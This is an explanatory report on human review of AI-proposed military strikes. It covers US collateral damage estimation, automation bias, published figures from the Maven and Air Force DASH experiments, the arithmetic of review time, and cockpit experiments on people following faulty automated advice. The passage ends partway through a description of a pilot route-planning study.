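# Human review of AI-proposed strikes under time pressure: automation bias and collateral risk

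## What does a person judge before a strike, and what is automation bias?

In human review of AI-proposed strikes, a person accepts or rejects the software's proposed target, weapon or engagement before anyone fires. The software is a decision-support system, which gathers information, ranks options or recommends an action. The reviewer may be a general with a legal adviser, a staff officer, or an operator at an air-defence console. Law and military policy leave the judgement about civilians to these reviewers, even where software now produces proposals faster than anyone can check them.

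Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. Psychologists took up the term in the 1990s, in research on airline cockpits. If people who review strikes are prone to it, human review is a weaker check than an organisation chart suggests. If they instead tend to reject good advice, civilians may lose whatever protection the machine could have given them. Recognising either fault requires some idea of what the reviewer is supposed to judge.

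### From a suspected target to an approved strike

Suppose intelligence officers suspect that an enemy is storing rockets in a warehouse on the edge of a town. The U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) reduces the judgment before a strike to five questions. Has someone positively identified the target? Are there civilians or protected objects within reach of the weapon's effects? Would another weapon, or another way of using the same one, spare them and still achieve the objective? If not, how many civilian casualties should the commander expect? Would that harm be excessive compared with the advantage gained, or does a higher commander have to decide?

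Positive identification means establishing from observation what the target is. Staff may rely on sight, electronic emissions, biometric data or, for aircraft, identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query and coded reply. They identify the target while building the case for it and again just before the attack. If they cannot identify it, the process stops. Intelligence agencies such as the CIA also vet a proposed target before they approve it, according to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online*. Staff then check the warehouse against the rules of engagement, the orders that limit when a force may fire, and ask whether it serves civilians as well as the enemy. A warehouse that holds rockets at one end and the town's flour at the other is "dual-use" and gets the most demanding analysis.

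Next, a weaponeer, the specialist who matches munitions to targets, looks for a warhead, a fuze and an aim point that will destroy the rockets. A collateral damage analyst works out what the same choice would do to people living nearby. The two have to talk, because an option that is safer for those people can be less effective against the rockets. A smaller bomb may leave half the rockets intact, and moving the aim point away from a house may also move it away from the rockets.

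The commander then has the analyst's estimate, the intelligence, a legal adviser's opinion and an idea of the military value of destroying the rockets. Attacks may be aimed only at military objectives, and two further legal rules bear on the decision. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be, in the words of the 1977 Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule of precautions requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, to choose means that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and to call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The United States has not ratified Protocol I, but the 2015 instruction contains the proportionality rule in nearly the same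 words.

Both rules concern what a commander could reasonably expect at the time. A high death toll alone doesn't make a strike unlawful, and a strike may have been unlawful when ordered even if it killed nobody. The quality of the reviewer's information and the effort that went into checking it therefore matter a good deal.

### How American analysts estimate collateral damage

Collateral damage estimation predicts how many civilians and civilian objects a given weapon would harm at a given place and time. The American method is set out in an instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The first version under the current number, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), replaced a 2007 manual. Revisions followed in 2012 and December 2015. The 2015 edition seems to be the newest one available to the public, but it is no longer in force. The Joint Targeting School's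 *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites an edition dated 31 July 2024, three letters later in the series. The school still teaches the five levels of the 2015 text, so the basic structure has survived, but the details may have changed, and at least one important provision was dropped in 2018.

The analyst starts with the crudest and most cautious assumption and refines it only as far as necessary. At Level 1 she measures a single distance, the collateral effects radius, outward from the edge of the warehouse. This radius is large enough to cover nearly every conventional weapon in the American inventory, and the ground inside it is called the collateral hazard area. If that area contains no civilian object, and the warehouse has no civilian use and no chemical or environmental hazard, the estimate is "low" and the analysis ends. The commander may then use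 practically any conventional weapon.

If a farmhouse is inside the line, the estimate is "high" and the analyst moves to Level 2, where she assumes a guided weapon but not yet a particular one, so the radius shrinks. At Level 3 she picks a specific warhead and fuze. At Level 4 she usually requires a guided bomb to explode only once it is inside the target building or underground, so that walls or soil absorb the fragments, and she considers how well nearby buildings would resist blast. If the farmhouse is still inside the line, she estimates casualties at Level 5. Some cases go to Level 5 regardless of distance, including dual-use targets and sites where the enemy is using people as unwitting or involuntary shields.

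Each radius stands for a tolerated risk. At the first three levels, a person standing in the open at its edge, in a summer-weight uniform, should have less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. At Level 4 the concern is buildings, because people indoors mostly suffer from collapsing structures, and the limit is a 1 per cent chance of structural damage from blast. The radius also has to absorb aiming error, which has two parts. CE90 is the radius around the aim point within which 90 per cent of munitions should land. TLE90 is the distance within which the target's true position should lie 90 per cent of the time. The method combines them as a root sum square:

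TE90 = √(CE90² + TLE90²)

Errors of 3 and 4 metres, for instance, give a total of 5 metres. Both errors are for a bomb that works as designed and is aimed at the correct building. The formula doesn't account for the chance that the rockets are in a different warehouse.

Each level adds safety but also adds restrictions on the weapon. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that these restrictions raise the risk to the mission and sometimes to the force that carries it out.

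At Level 5 the analyst fills in a worksheet. For each affected building she multiplies length by width by number of floors to get the total area, then estimates what fraction of it the weapon would affect. She looks up the expected number of people per 1,000 square feet for that kind of building, by day, by night and during special events such as religious holidays. Then she applies

casualty estimate = (affected square feet ÷ 1,000) × population density × casualty factor

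The casualty factor is either 1.0 or 0.25. It is 1.0 for people in the open within the relevant radius and for people in a building that the inner half of the radius touches. It is 0.25 for people in a building that only the outer half touches.

For example, an apartment block near the warehouse might measure 100 feet by 50 and have four floors, giving it 20,000 square feet, half of which lies in the outer ring. The population figures are for illustration only. With 5 people per 1,000 square feet at night, the estimate is 10 × 5 × 0.25 = 12.5 casualties, which the analyst rounds up to 13. With 2 people per 1,000 square feet by day, the estimate is 5. If the commander may accept at most 10 casualties without asking, the estimate counts as "low", provided the attack takes place by day.

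Suppose that families from a bombed district moved into the block last week and the true daytime density is 15. The same arithmetic then gives 38. The earlier estimate was multiplied correctly but used an outdated density.

### The number that sent a decision upward

The limit in that example is the non-combatant casualty cutoff value. Under the 2015 instruction, a target was "5-High" if the casualty estimate exceeded the cutoff for every possible time of attack. The secretary of defence or the president then made the decision, unless one of them had delegated it.

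Defense Daily traced the number to the first night of the war in Afghanistan, in October 2001. Peter Gersten, a retired air force colonel who ran the Predator drone cell, recalled that his team had watched the Taliban leader Mullah Omar walk to his car with four people around him. The team thought the four were bodyguards, but a lawyer at headquarters in Florida said they could not prove it, and Omar drove away. Commanders afterwards wanted an agreed figure that would settle such arguments in advance. The figure was 30 for the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration.

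The legal test is whether the expected civilian casualties are excessive relative to the military advantage, not whether they exceed the cutoff. Thirteen expected casualties may be excessive for a strike on a few rockets but not for one on a headquarters. The cutoff also couldn't have settled the dispute over Omar's companions, because someone still had to decide whether to count them as civilians.

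The Pentagon dropped the cutoff from the method in 2018. Its spokesman told Defense Daily that the values had been neither effective nor useful. Chris Woods of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, disagreed. In his experience, a low limit reduced civilian harm because it made commanders think about who was on the ground. Gersten's own account gives some support to both views. He sometimes woke the head of US Central Command at night to ask for a higher limit, and was told each time to do what he thought best. Referring a decision upward can add a second judgement, but in his account it mostly left him with his own. The current rule for when a decision must go to a higher commander does not appear to be public.

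### What arithmetic can settle

Computers calculate distances, radii, floor areas and expected occupancy well, and automated tools have done part of this work for years. At the Joint Targeting School, students learn the estimation method over five days and must score 80 per cent in each of two examinations. The lesson on automated estimation comes after both examinations, and the school does not test students on it.

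Even so, the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn analysts and commanders against taking the results for "ground truth, an exact science, or flawless data". The 2015 method's omissions explain the caution. It did not count people whose presence nobody could predict with reasonable certainty, such as drivers on a passing road or pedestrians in the street. It assumed that the weapon would work as designed. It did not account for secondary explosions, which happen when a bomb sets off munitions or fuel stored at the target and are a real possibility at a warehouse full of rockets. Direct-fire weapons such as tank guns and aircraft cannon were exempt from the procedure.

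A strike on a house in west Mosul on 17 March 2017 went wrong at two of these points. As Defense Daily recounts it, American forces dropped one guided bomb with a delayed fuze on two snipers on the second floor. According to the Pentagon, the bomb killed the snipers but also set off explosives that Islamic State had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. The general who approved the strike did not know that civilians were inside, and the investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known. The careful choice of fuze did little to protect the civilians because no one had counted them or modelled the building's contents.

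A person still has three judgements to make after the calculation. One is whether the target has been correctly identified. The Joint Chiefs note, in a footnote to the first of their five questions, that operational feedback indicates most collateral damage incidents come from misidentified targets. Under the same edition, the analyst is not primarily responsible for identification and only confirms that someone has done it. A wrong identification can therefore pass through all five levels and still receive a precise, reassuring estimate.

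The reviewer also judges whether the information is current. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told commands to use imagery no more than 90 days old, or 180 days if nothing suggested a change in the area. The 2015 text requires an analyst who has no imagery under 90 days old to report the added risk to the commander. Much can change in three months in a town under bombardment, as the example of the families in the apartment block shows. A reviewer who sees "5 casualties, day" on a screen cannot tell from the figure whether it is based on last night's video or on a generic table.

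The last question is whether the harm would be excessive. There is no formula for weighing rockets destroyed against civilians killed, and the method does not include one. The French armed forces' joint doctrine centre similarly presents the estimate as a decision-support tool, not a restrictive framework (CICDE, 2014). This leaves room for a commander's judgement, which may be good or bad.

The accuracy of the estimates is disputed. The Pentagon told Defense Daily that too many factors affect civilian casualties for statistics on a single tool to be generally practical. Larry Lewis, an author of a 2010 study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed, writing that the Pentagon needs such statistics because predicted and actual harm differ. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, said that nobody checks the predicted deaths against the real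 ones, and that his own team had used old census figures. Defense Daily's *U.S. Collateral Damage Estimation Process Could Benefit from Real-World Data* notes that the 2010 study called for such checks and that a follow-up repeated the call in 2018. Garlasco allowed that the estimates may be too high or too low, and the method is deliberately pessimistic in some respects, such as using radii that its designers rounded up. But without a comparison of predicted and actual deaths, a reviewer has no sound basis for deciding how far to trust an estimate.

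### Less time, and a different mistake

The warehouse is a deliberate target, which will still be there tomorrow, so staff can take days to assess it. They have much less time for a rocket launcher that has just driven out from under a bridge. The military calls pursuing such targets dynamic targeting. In these cases the Joint Chiefs of Staff allow a quick "field" estimate, which an aircrew, a forward observer or a controller on the ground usually gives by voice. They describe this estimate as a degraded mode that creates more risk. It normally omits Level 4, though somebody in the approval chain should be a certified analyst. If the launcher is moving, the estimate also has to account for where it will be when the bomb arrives.

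The same officers also worry that too much caution could keep people from acting. They write that the method should not be the sole reason to delay fire on a lawful target, and that it does not limit the right of self-defence. So a reviewer with little time faces the same legal questions as one with plenty, but with less evidence and some pressure not to be the person who let the launcher escape.

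Air defence differs in the judgement required as well as in speed. The operator sees a track, a moving symbol with a height, a speed and a heading, and has to decide whether it is an attacker. Population tables matter little, because the main danger is misidentifying an aircraft, and the people at risk are the friendly crew or few hundred passengers on board. Identification friend or foe (IFF) systems give only limited help. A coded military reply is good evidence of a friend, but civil aircraft use some of the same reply modes, and silence may mean an enemy, a broken transponder or a wrong setting. Waiting is also dangerous, since a real missile will hit whatever the battery was protecting.

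### Following too readily, and not readily enough

In each of these settings, a machine may supply the identification, the estimate or the recommendation. Automation bias can then lead to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice despite available information that contradicts it. For example, the software labels a lorry as a rocket launcher, and the reviewer approves the strike even though the live video shows men unloading sacks of flour. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine gave no alert. For example, a field report on the reviewer's desk mentions that a clinic opened last week in the house next door, but the map display shows no warning and the reviewer does not notice the clinic.

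Both definitions apply only if evidence was available to the reviewer. A reviewer who had no video and no field report was badly informed, which is a separate problem that needs a different remedy.

Complacency is checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. For example, a reviewer stops opening the video after two hundred good proposals in a row, although the system is wrong about one time in fifty. Complacency describes how someone monitors the system, so it can go on for weeks without consequence until a wrong proposal arrives. Some reduction in checking is sensible when a machine is very reliable, which is why people don't redo a calculator's long division by hand.

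Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, in which a person gives a machine's advice less weight than it deserves. For example, an officer sees the software badly overestimate how many people are in one building and from then on relies on his own guesses, even though the software's estimates have been closer than his over the past months. The same officer may show both faults if he follows the software on identification, where he has no opinion of his own, but overrules it on occupancy because he has his own estimate.

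Agreement with a machine is therefore weak evidence of automation bias. A reviewer who accepts 98 proposals out of 100 may be biased, or may be working with a system that is right that often.

### How much the machine decides

Researchers use a ten-level scale to describe the division of labour between person and computer. The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised it in 1978 for remotely controlled undersea vehicles, and its wording varies slightly in later versions.

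| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| **3** | **Narrows the options to a few** |
| **4** | **Recommends one option** |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| **6** | **Acts unless the person vetoes in a limited time** |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
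| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer itself decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

Level 3 software might show an officer the four most likely launch sites in a valley and leave the choice to her, so she has to compare them. Level 4 software recommends one site, and she can agree without comparing it with the others. At Level 6 the software fires unless she stops it. An air-defence battery in automatic mode can work this way, because an incoming missile may leave no time for anything slower.

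Up to Level 5, the human is in the loop, meaning the machine does not act until a person approves. At Level 6, the human is on the loop, and the machine acts unless someone stops it. The scale measures the human's authority but not their effort. If an operator approves every proposal within seconds, a Level 5 system may produce much the same results as a Level 6 system, and people dispute whether such an operator has really decided anything. A system can also operate at different levels for different tasks, such as Level 4 for choosing a target and Level 1 for judging proportionality.

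### Measuring a reviewer

Describing how well a reviewer does requires two figures. The catch rate is the share of the machine's wrong proposals that the reviewer rejects. The false rejection rate is the share of its correct proposals that the reviewer rejects.

If 900 of 1,000 proposals are correct and 100 are wrong, a reviewer who approves everything makes the right decision 90 per cent of the time but catches no errors. A reviewer who rejects everything catches every error but also blocks every correct proposal. One who tosses a coin catches about half of the errors and rejects about half of the correct proposals. That 50 per cent catch rate would look respectable in a report that left out the share of correct proposals rejected.

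A useful reviewer might reject 80 of the 100 wrong proposals and 90 of the 900 correct ones, for a catch rate of 80 per cent and a false rejection rate of 10 per cent. She approves 830 strikes, 20 of them wrong. A superior then warns her that the software makes mistakes, and she becomes stricter, rejecting 90 of the wrong proposals and 450 of the correct ones. By rejecting more proposals overall, she raises her catch rate to 90 per cent, but she is no better at telling correct proposals from wrong ones. Ten fewer wrong strikes may well be worth 360 more missed targets, depending on what the targets were and what they went on to do. The catch rate alone doesn't show this trade-off, because it leaves out the rise in false rejections to 50 per cent. Better information, or more time to use it, might raise the catch rate without raising the false rejection rate.

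A proposed strike can be wrong in several ways. The target may be misidentified, its location may be out of date, the estimate of civilian harm may leave out an apartment block full of people, or the harm may be out of proportion to the military gain. A reviewer may be good at catching one of these errors and very bad at catching another. Experimenters can test this by planting errors of a known kind and counting how many people notice. Staff in a war can seldom run such a test, because they learn of some wrong strikes only through later investigation and may never learn which of the proposals they rejected were correct.

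## How much time does machine speed leave for each judgement?

A reviewer needs time to open the video, read the field report and ask how old the population figures are. Software can reduce that time by producing more proposals and by letting a force operate with fewer people.

### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The best-known figures concern the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI targeting software, whose lead contractor is Palantir. Maven puts satellite images, drone video and other data on one map, marks possible targets and passes strike requests up the chain of command. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the targeting cell of the army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used Maven in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, with a cell that handled time-critical targets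 in the Iraq war that began in 2003. According to the brief, the corps matched the Iraq cell's performance with roughly 20 people, where the Iraq cell had more than 2,000 staff.

Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise, but did not run a trial. She gives no figures for targets, times or errors for either cell, and she doesn't define "performance". The two headcounts may also cover different kinds of work, since the larger one seems to include support staff. The exercises ended with live fire at practice targets, which had no civilians living nearby.

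*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites Probasco's brief for a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately. But the factor of 100 is the ratio of the two headcounts, and Probasco makes no such claim about time.

In *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, Matt Mande and Gregory Allen write that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, ten times what was possible before. They also quote an unnamed intelligence official who credited image recognition with a tenfold gain in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold gain. No published method supports either claim.

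Faster targeting does not have to mean less human analysis of each target. Drew Cukor, the retired marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled that people once spent 97 per cent of their time getting the data together and 3 per cent analysing it. If software took over all the gathering, a commander could keep the same staff and have them analyse each target far more carefully, or cut the staff to 3 per cent and leave the amount of analysis unchanged. But a cut from 2,000 people to 20 leaves only 1 per cent of the staff. Taken literally, the two figures imply that human analysis per target would fall by two-thirds, though software might make up some of the difference. Both figures are imprecise, so this is only a rough guide.

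According to Probasco, army leaders hope Maven will help firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting targets dismissed as well as targets chosen. That is one every 3.6 seconds. If a cell of 20 people shared the decisions equally and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's attention.

### What the Air Force measured

The US Air Force has published more detail about its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments. Software teams spend about two weeks building tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The battle managers try the tools in simulated combat.

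In the first experiment, in April 2025, the software recommended ways for a crew to respond to something it had found, from attacking it to resupplying it. According to an official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), battle managers ran one scenario without help and then similar but not identical ones with the tools. Average decision time fell to about a seventh, and the software produced three times as many valid solutions. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the effort, said the software's errors were "on par with human error". Practice may explain some of the gain in speed, since the unaided run came first.

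In July 2025 a second experiment tested software that matched weapons to identified targets. Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team that runs the series, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. That makes the software about 400 times faster per plan. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Colonel John Ohlund, by then the team's director, put the gain in speed much lower, at sixteen-fold, and neither officer explained the difference.

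Ohlund added that two companies' tools had each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, about 300 per problem. At ten seconds per solution, a person would need almost 17 hours to look at all of one tool's solutions. The tools ranked their options so a battle manager could start from the top of a list, but the ranking then largely determines which options a person looks at.

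Claude said that some of the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor proposed for a cloudy day. Breaking Defense pointed out that subtle errors are harder to catch than absurd ones. The sensor error could also matter to civilians, because the standard collateral damage estimate assumes that the weapon will work as designed. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks, and expected later versions to do better.

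The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that overall accuracy was on par with that of people. It also reports that one tool's recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time, and that a single change to its algorithm would have raised that above 90 per cent. The Air Force's own 711th Human Performance Wing collected the data on operators' performance and workload.

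The software did best in the third experiment, in September 2025, which involved assembling whole plans, with routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. People took around 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options were "viable and tactically valid", as Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026). The software took less than a minute, and the best tool scored 97 per cent. Ohlund said his team had observed no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output.

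He was more cautious in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put people under stress and given them an hour to solve problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a drifting warship. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of briefing, but the company behind the best tool had first reformatted all the data for it. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

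The comparison also sets the best tool against people in general, and Henley gives no score for the other tools. According to Breaking Defense, the Air Force itself evaluated the plans. Neither account names the assessors or mentions whether they knew which plans came from software. A "viable" plan is also not necessarily lawful. DefenseScoop noted of the second experiment that battle managers weigh the risk to civilians when they choose a weapon, but the published scores have no separate figure for it.

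In May 2026 the Air Force linked a tool that proposed actions to one that matched weapons to them and a third that built the plan. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes a captain who said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could now finish five or six in that time. That leaves roughly ten minutes for each, though he didn't say how much of that time was spent checking. Ohlund told reporters that analysis of the data was still under way, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). Errors can also accumulate across linked tools. If each of three tools were right 90 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right 73 per cent of the time.

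The Air Force ran another DASH experiment in July 2026. Software measured each run as it happened, but the official account, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no figures for speed or usable plans.

The officers in charge expect a person to catch the software's mistakes. Claude wants a human in the loop "for the foreseeable future" to make sure plans are viable, and the commander of the host squadron told SIGNAL Media that a human will always make the final decision. But the figures they have released cover only how fast options appear and how many are valid, not how often people catch the errors. There is therefore no public measure yet of how well battle managers spot a mistake such as an infrared weapon proposed for a cloudy day.

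### The arithmetic of review

The average time available for a proposal follows from three numbers:

time per proposal = reviewers × working minutes ÷ proposals

Suppose that four reviewers each work 600 minutes a day. With 200 proposals they have 12 minutes for each, and with 1,000 they have 2.4. The number of wrong strikes that get past them is

wrong strikes = proposals × share that are wrong × (1 − catch rate)

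The table assumes that 10 per cent of proposals are wrong. All its numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real system or unit.

| Proposals a day | Minutes for each | Wrong proposals | Wrong strikes if reviewers catch 80% | Wrong strikes if reviewers catch 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 12 | 20 | 4 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 100 | 20 | 60 |

Going from 200 proposals to 1,000 at the same catch rate raises the number of wrong strikes from 4 to 20 through scale alone. The force also carries out five times as many correct strikes, so the proportion of its strikes that are wrong stays the same, but the extra 16 wrong strikes still harm more people.

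The other 40 wrong strikes come from worse review. If haste halves the catch rate to 40 per cent, 60 wrong strikes pass instead of 20, and the proportion of strikes that are wrong also rises. That drop is an assumption, and only experiments can show whether haste causes it.

A commander who wants 1,000 proposals a day and no more than 4 wrong strikes has a few options, none of them easy. The reviewers could raise their catch rate from 80 to 96 per cent. The developers could cut the share of wrong proposals from 10 per cent to 2, provided the reviewers still caught 80 per cent of those that remained. Hiring more reviewers wouldn't be enough, because twenty reviewers would have 12 minutes per proposal again but, at an 80 per cent catch rate, would still let 20 wrong strikes through.

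### What the arithmetic leaves out

When proposals arrive in bursts, reviewers have less time for each one than the average suggests. If half of the 200 proposals arrive within one hour, the four reviewers have 2.4 minutes for each of those and 21.6 minutes for each of the rest, though the average is still 12 minutes. A battle manager at the second DASH experiment told DefenseScoop that his job was difficult because "we get so many taskings at once".

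Proposals also differ in how much checking they need. A launcher alone in the desert may take a minute. If 800 of the 1,000 proposals are like that, the reviewers can spend 8 minutes on each of the other 200. This works only if someone sorts the proposals correctly, and a misidentified target can look like an easy case. For example, a lorry carrying flour through an empty desert looks easy to a reviewer who has already accepted that it is a launcher.

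Several people may review the same proposal. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, British targeting doctrine has a legal adviser answer whether a force could lawfully strike and a policy adviser answer whether it should. Adding reviewers leaves less time for each judgement. If two of the four reviewers must see each of the 1,000 proposals, each has 1.2 minutes per proposal. Two reviewers may still catch more errors than one. If each catches 40 per cent of errors, together they would catch 64 per cent, provided they judge independently and either can stop a strike. If the second just trusts the first, the figure stays at 40 per cent. Giving both a veto would also block more of the correct proposals.

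Software can shorten the checking. Before Maven, analysts might consult several disconnected systems, and sometimes printouts from terminals in different places, according to CSIS. If a reviewer spent ten of her 12 minutes fetching evidence, she had two left to think, so 2.4 minutes with everything on one screen could give her slightly more. The essay in War on the Rocks proposes a second AI system to challenge each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds, but concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can take up the time the machine saved. A reviewer who sees only what the software has gathered may also miss a field report that the software missed.

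Leaving these things out can make a figure look worse than it is. The same essay divides 24 hours by 1,000 strikes, the tempo widely cited for the war with Iran, and gets roughly 86 seconds per targeting decision. This is the average gap between strikes, and it would equal the time for each decision only if one team had handled every target in turn, around the clock, on the day itself. Twenty teams working in parallel would have had almost 29 minutes for each target, and staff may have examined many of the targets long before.

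### An incoming missile and a chosen tempo

Suppose a radar detects a missile 60 kilometres away, flying at one kilometre per second towards the battery. The crew has at most a minute, and less in practice because their own missile needs time to reach the target. The formula for review time doesn't help here, because the incoming missile's distance and speed set the deadline, and adding operators does not extend it. This is the strongest argument for an air-defence battery's automatic mode, which works within limits that people set in advance.

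An attack on a warehouse has no deadline of that kind. If 1,000 such proposals are waiting and reviewers have 2.4 minutes for each, time is short because of decisions about how many targets to strike by what date and how many people to assign to review. A commander can change either decision. He may have good military reasons not to, such as hitting an enemy's depots before the enemy can empty them, but he is then choosing to give up some care for speed.

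Many cases lie in between. A launcher that has left its hiding place may be gone in ten minutes, and if the strike is delayed, it may fire first and kill soldiers or people in a town. Speed can also protect civilians near a target, because a family has less time to move in next door between the last look and the strike. And a force that always decides more slowly than its enemy may lose. The War on the Rocks essay says this competitive argument is "not necessarily wrong, but it is incomplete", because democracies also depend on allies and voters who believe that they use force with restraint.

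The essay's example is a wanted commander in a crowded district who is about to leave for an unknown destination. A strike would be lawful, but he is in contact with people exploring a ceasefire, and killing him would almost certainly end the talks. His departure sets a real deadline for the strike, but neither that deadline nor faster software settles whether letting him escape would be worse than losing the talks.

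Urgency therefore depends on the target. If 20 of the day's 1,000 proposals concern launchers that are about to move, four reviewers could divide them up, spend ten minutes on each, and finish in 50 minutes, provided the launchers didn't all appear at once. The warehouses could wait until the afternoon or the next day.

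## What did experiments on flight crews and flight tasks find?

Psychologists have planted errors in a machine's advice on cockpit tasks and measured how often people caught them. Some volunteers were airline pilots with thousands of flight hours, and others were undergraduates who took part for course credit. The most often quoted percentages come from the undergraduates, though later summaries do not always make this clear.

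### Eighty students and an imperfect aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, appears to describe the same experiment at greater length.

Eighty students each completed eight "flights" of just over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol over a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. A gauge went back to normal after ten seconds if the student didn't respond. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong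 but said that the gauges and the map never were.

Over 100 events, the aid gave no alert for six and a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without alerts (41 per cent), compared with 0.18 (3 per cent) for students without it. These misses were omission errors. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (about 65 per cent), which were commission errors, although the gauge or map that contradicted the aid was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of the aided students followed all six.

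In her discussion, Skitka also gives the students' accuracy on the silent events as 65 per cent, but the 2.44 misses out of six in her results work out to 59 per cent accuracy.

According to the published abstract, students without the aid outperformed those who had it. This is true of the events on which the aid failed, but the totals in Skitka's report favour the aid:

| Type of event | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
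|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 events that the aid missed | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Skitka doesn't give the unaided figure for the third row, but it follows from her totals. Aided students gave about 11 more correct responses than unaided students on ordinary events and about 6 fewer on events where the aid failed. They responded correctly to 94 per cent of the ordinary events, so their false rejection rate was at most 6 per cent.

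Every mistake counted equally in this task, so the aid was worth having. The balance could be different for strikes, where one wrong instruction may kill a family and 11 extra correct responses may not make up for those deaths.

### Airline pilots and a false fire warning

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens have replaced most of the dials. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the pilots flew simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. At one point the alerting system falsely announced an engine fire. During preparation, the experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could show whether a fire was real.

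Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine. But they wrote on a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

There was a case for shutting down the engine, since a pilot who waits to confirm a real fire may lose the aircraft. But the pilots broke a rule they themselves endorsed, and faulty memory may have kept them from realizing it. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots describing how they had reached their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A pilot might, for instance, recall a high temperature that no gauge had shown. After a mistaken strike, a reviewer could likewise sincerely report seeing a launch tube that was not in the video. A log of what the reviewer opened, and for how long, would be better evidence of a check than the reviewer's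 own account, though it wouldn't show what the reviewer noticed.

The trial did not include pilots without the alerting system, so it cannot show how many would have shut down the engine anyway. Aviation Today mentions a separate study by other researchers in which 25 per cent of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75 per cent of crews with equipment that sensed the problem automatically. The article does not give the number of crews.

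### A poor route that pilots had examined

Planning a route around a storm takes longer than answering a fire warning and is more like choosing among courses of action in the DASH experiments. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave four such planning problems to 30 pilots from eight major airlines. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying.

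Ten of them sketched their own detours on a map while the computer worked out fuel and arrival times. Another ten could also ask the computer for a route that kept turbulence and rain within limits they chose. The last ten had both tools, and the computer also proposed a detour as soon as a problem appeared.

The computer wrongly treated weather forecasts as certain. On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, it proposed an eastern route through the gap between two severe thunderstorms. Summer storms in Texas are volatile, and these two might have merged and closed the gap, so a western route was better. One of the ten pilots who could only sketch routes themselves chose the eastern route, as did three of the ten who could ask the computer for routes and four of the ten who received its proposal automatically.

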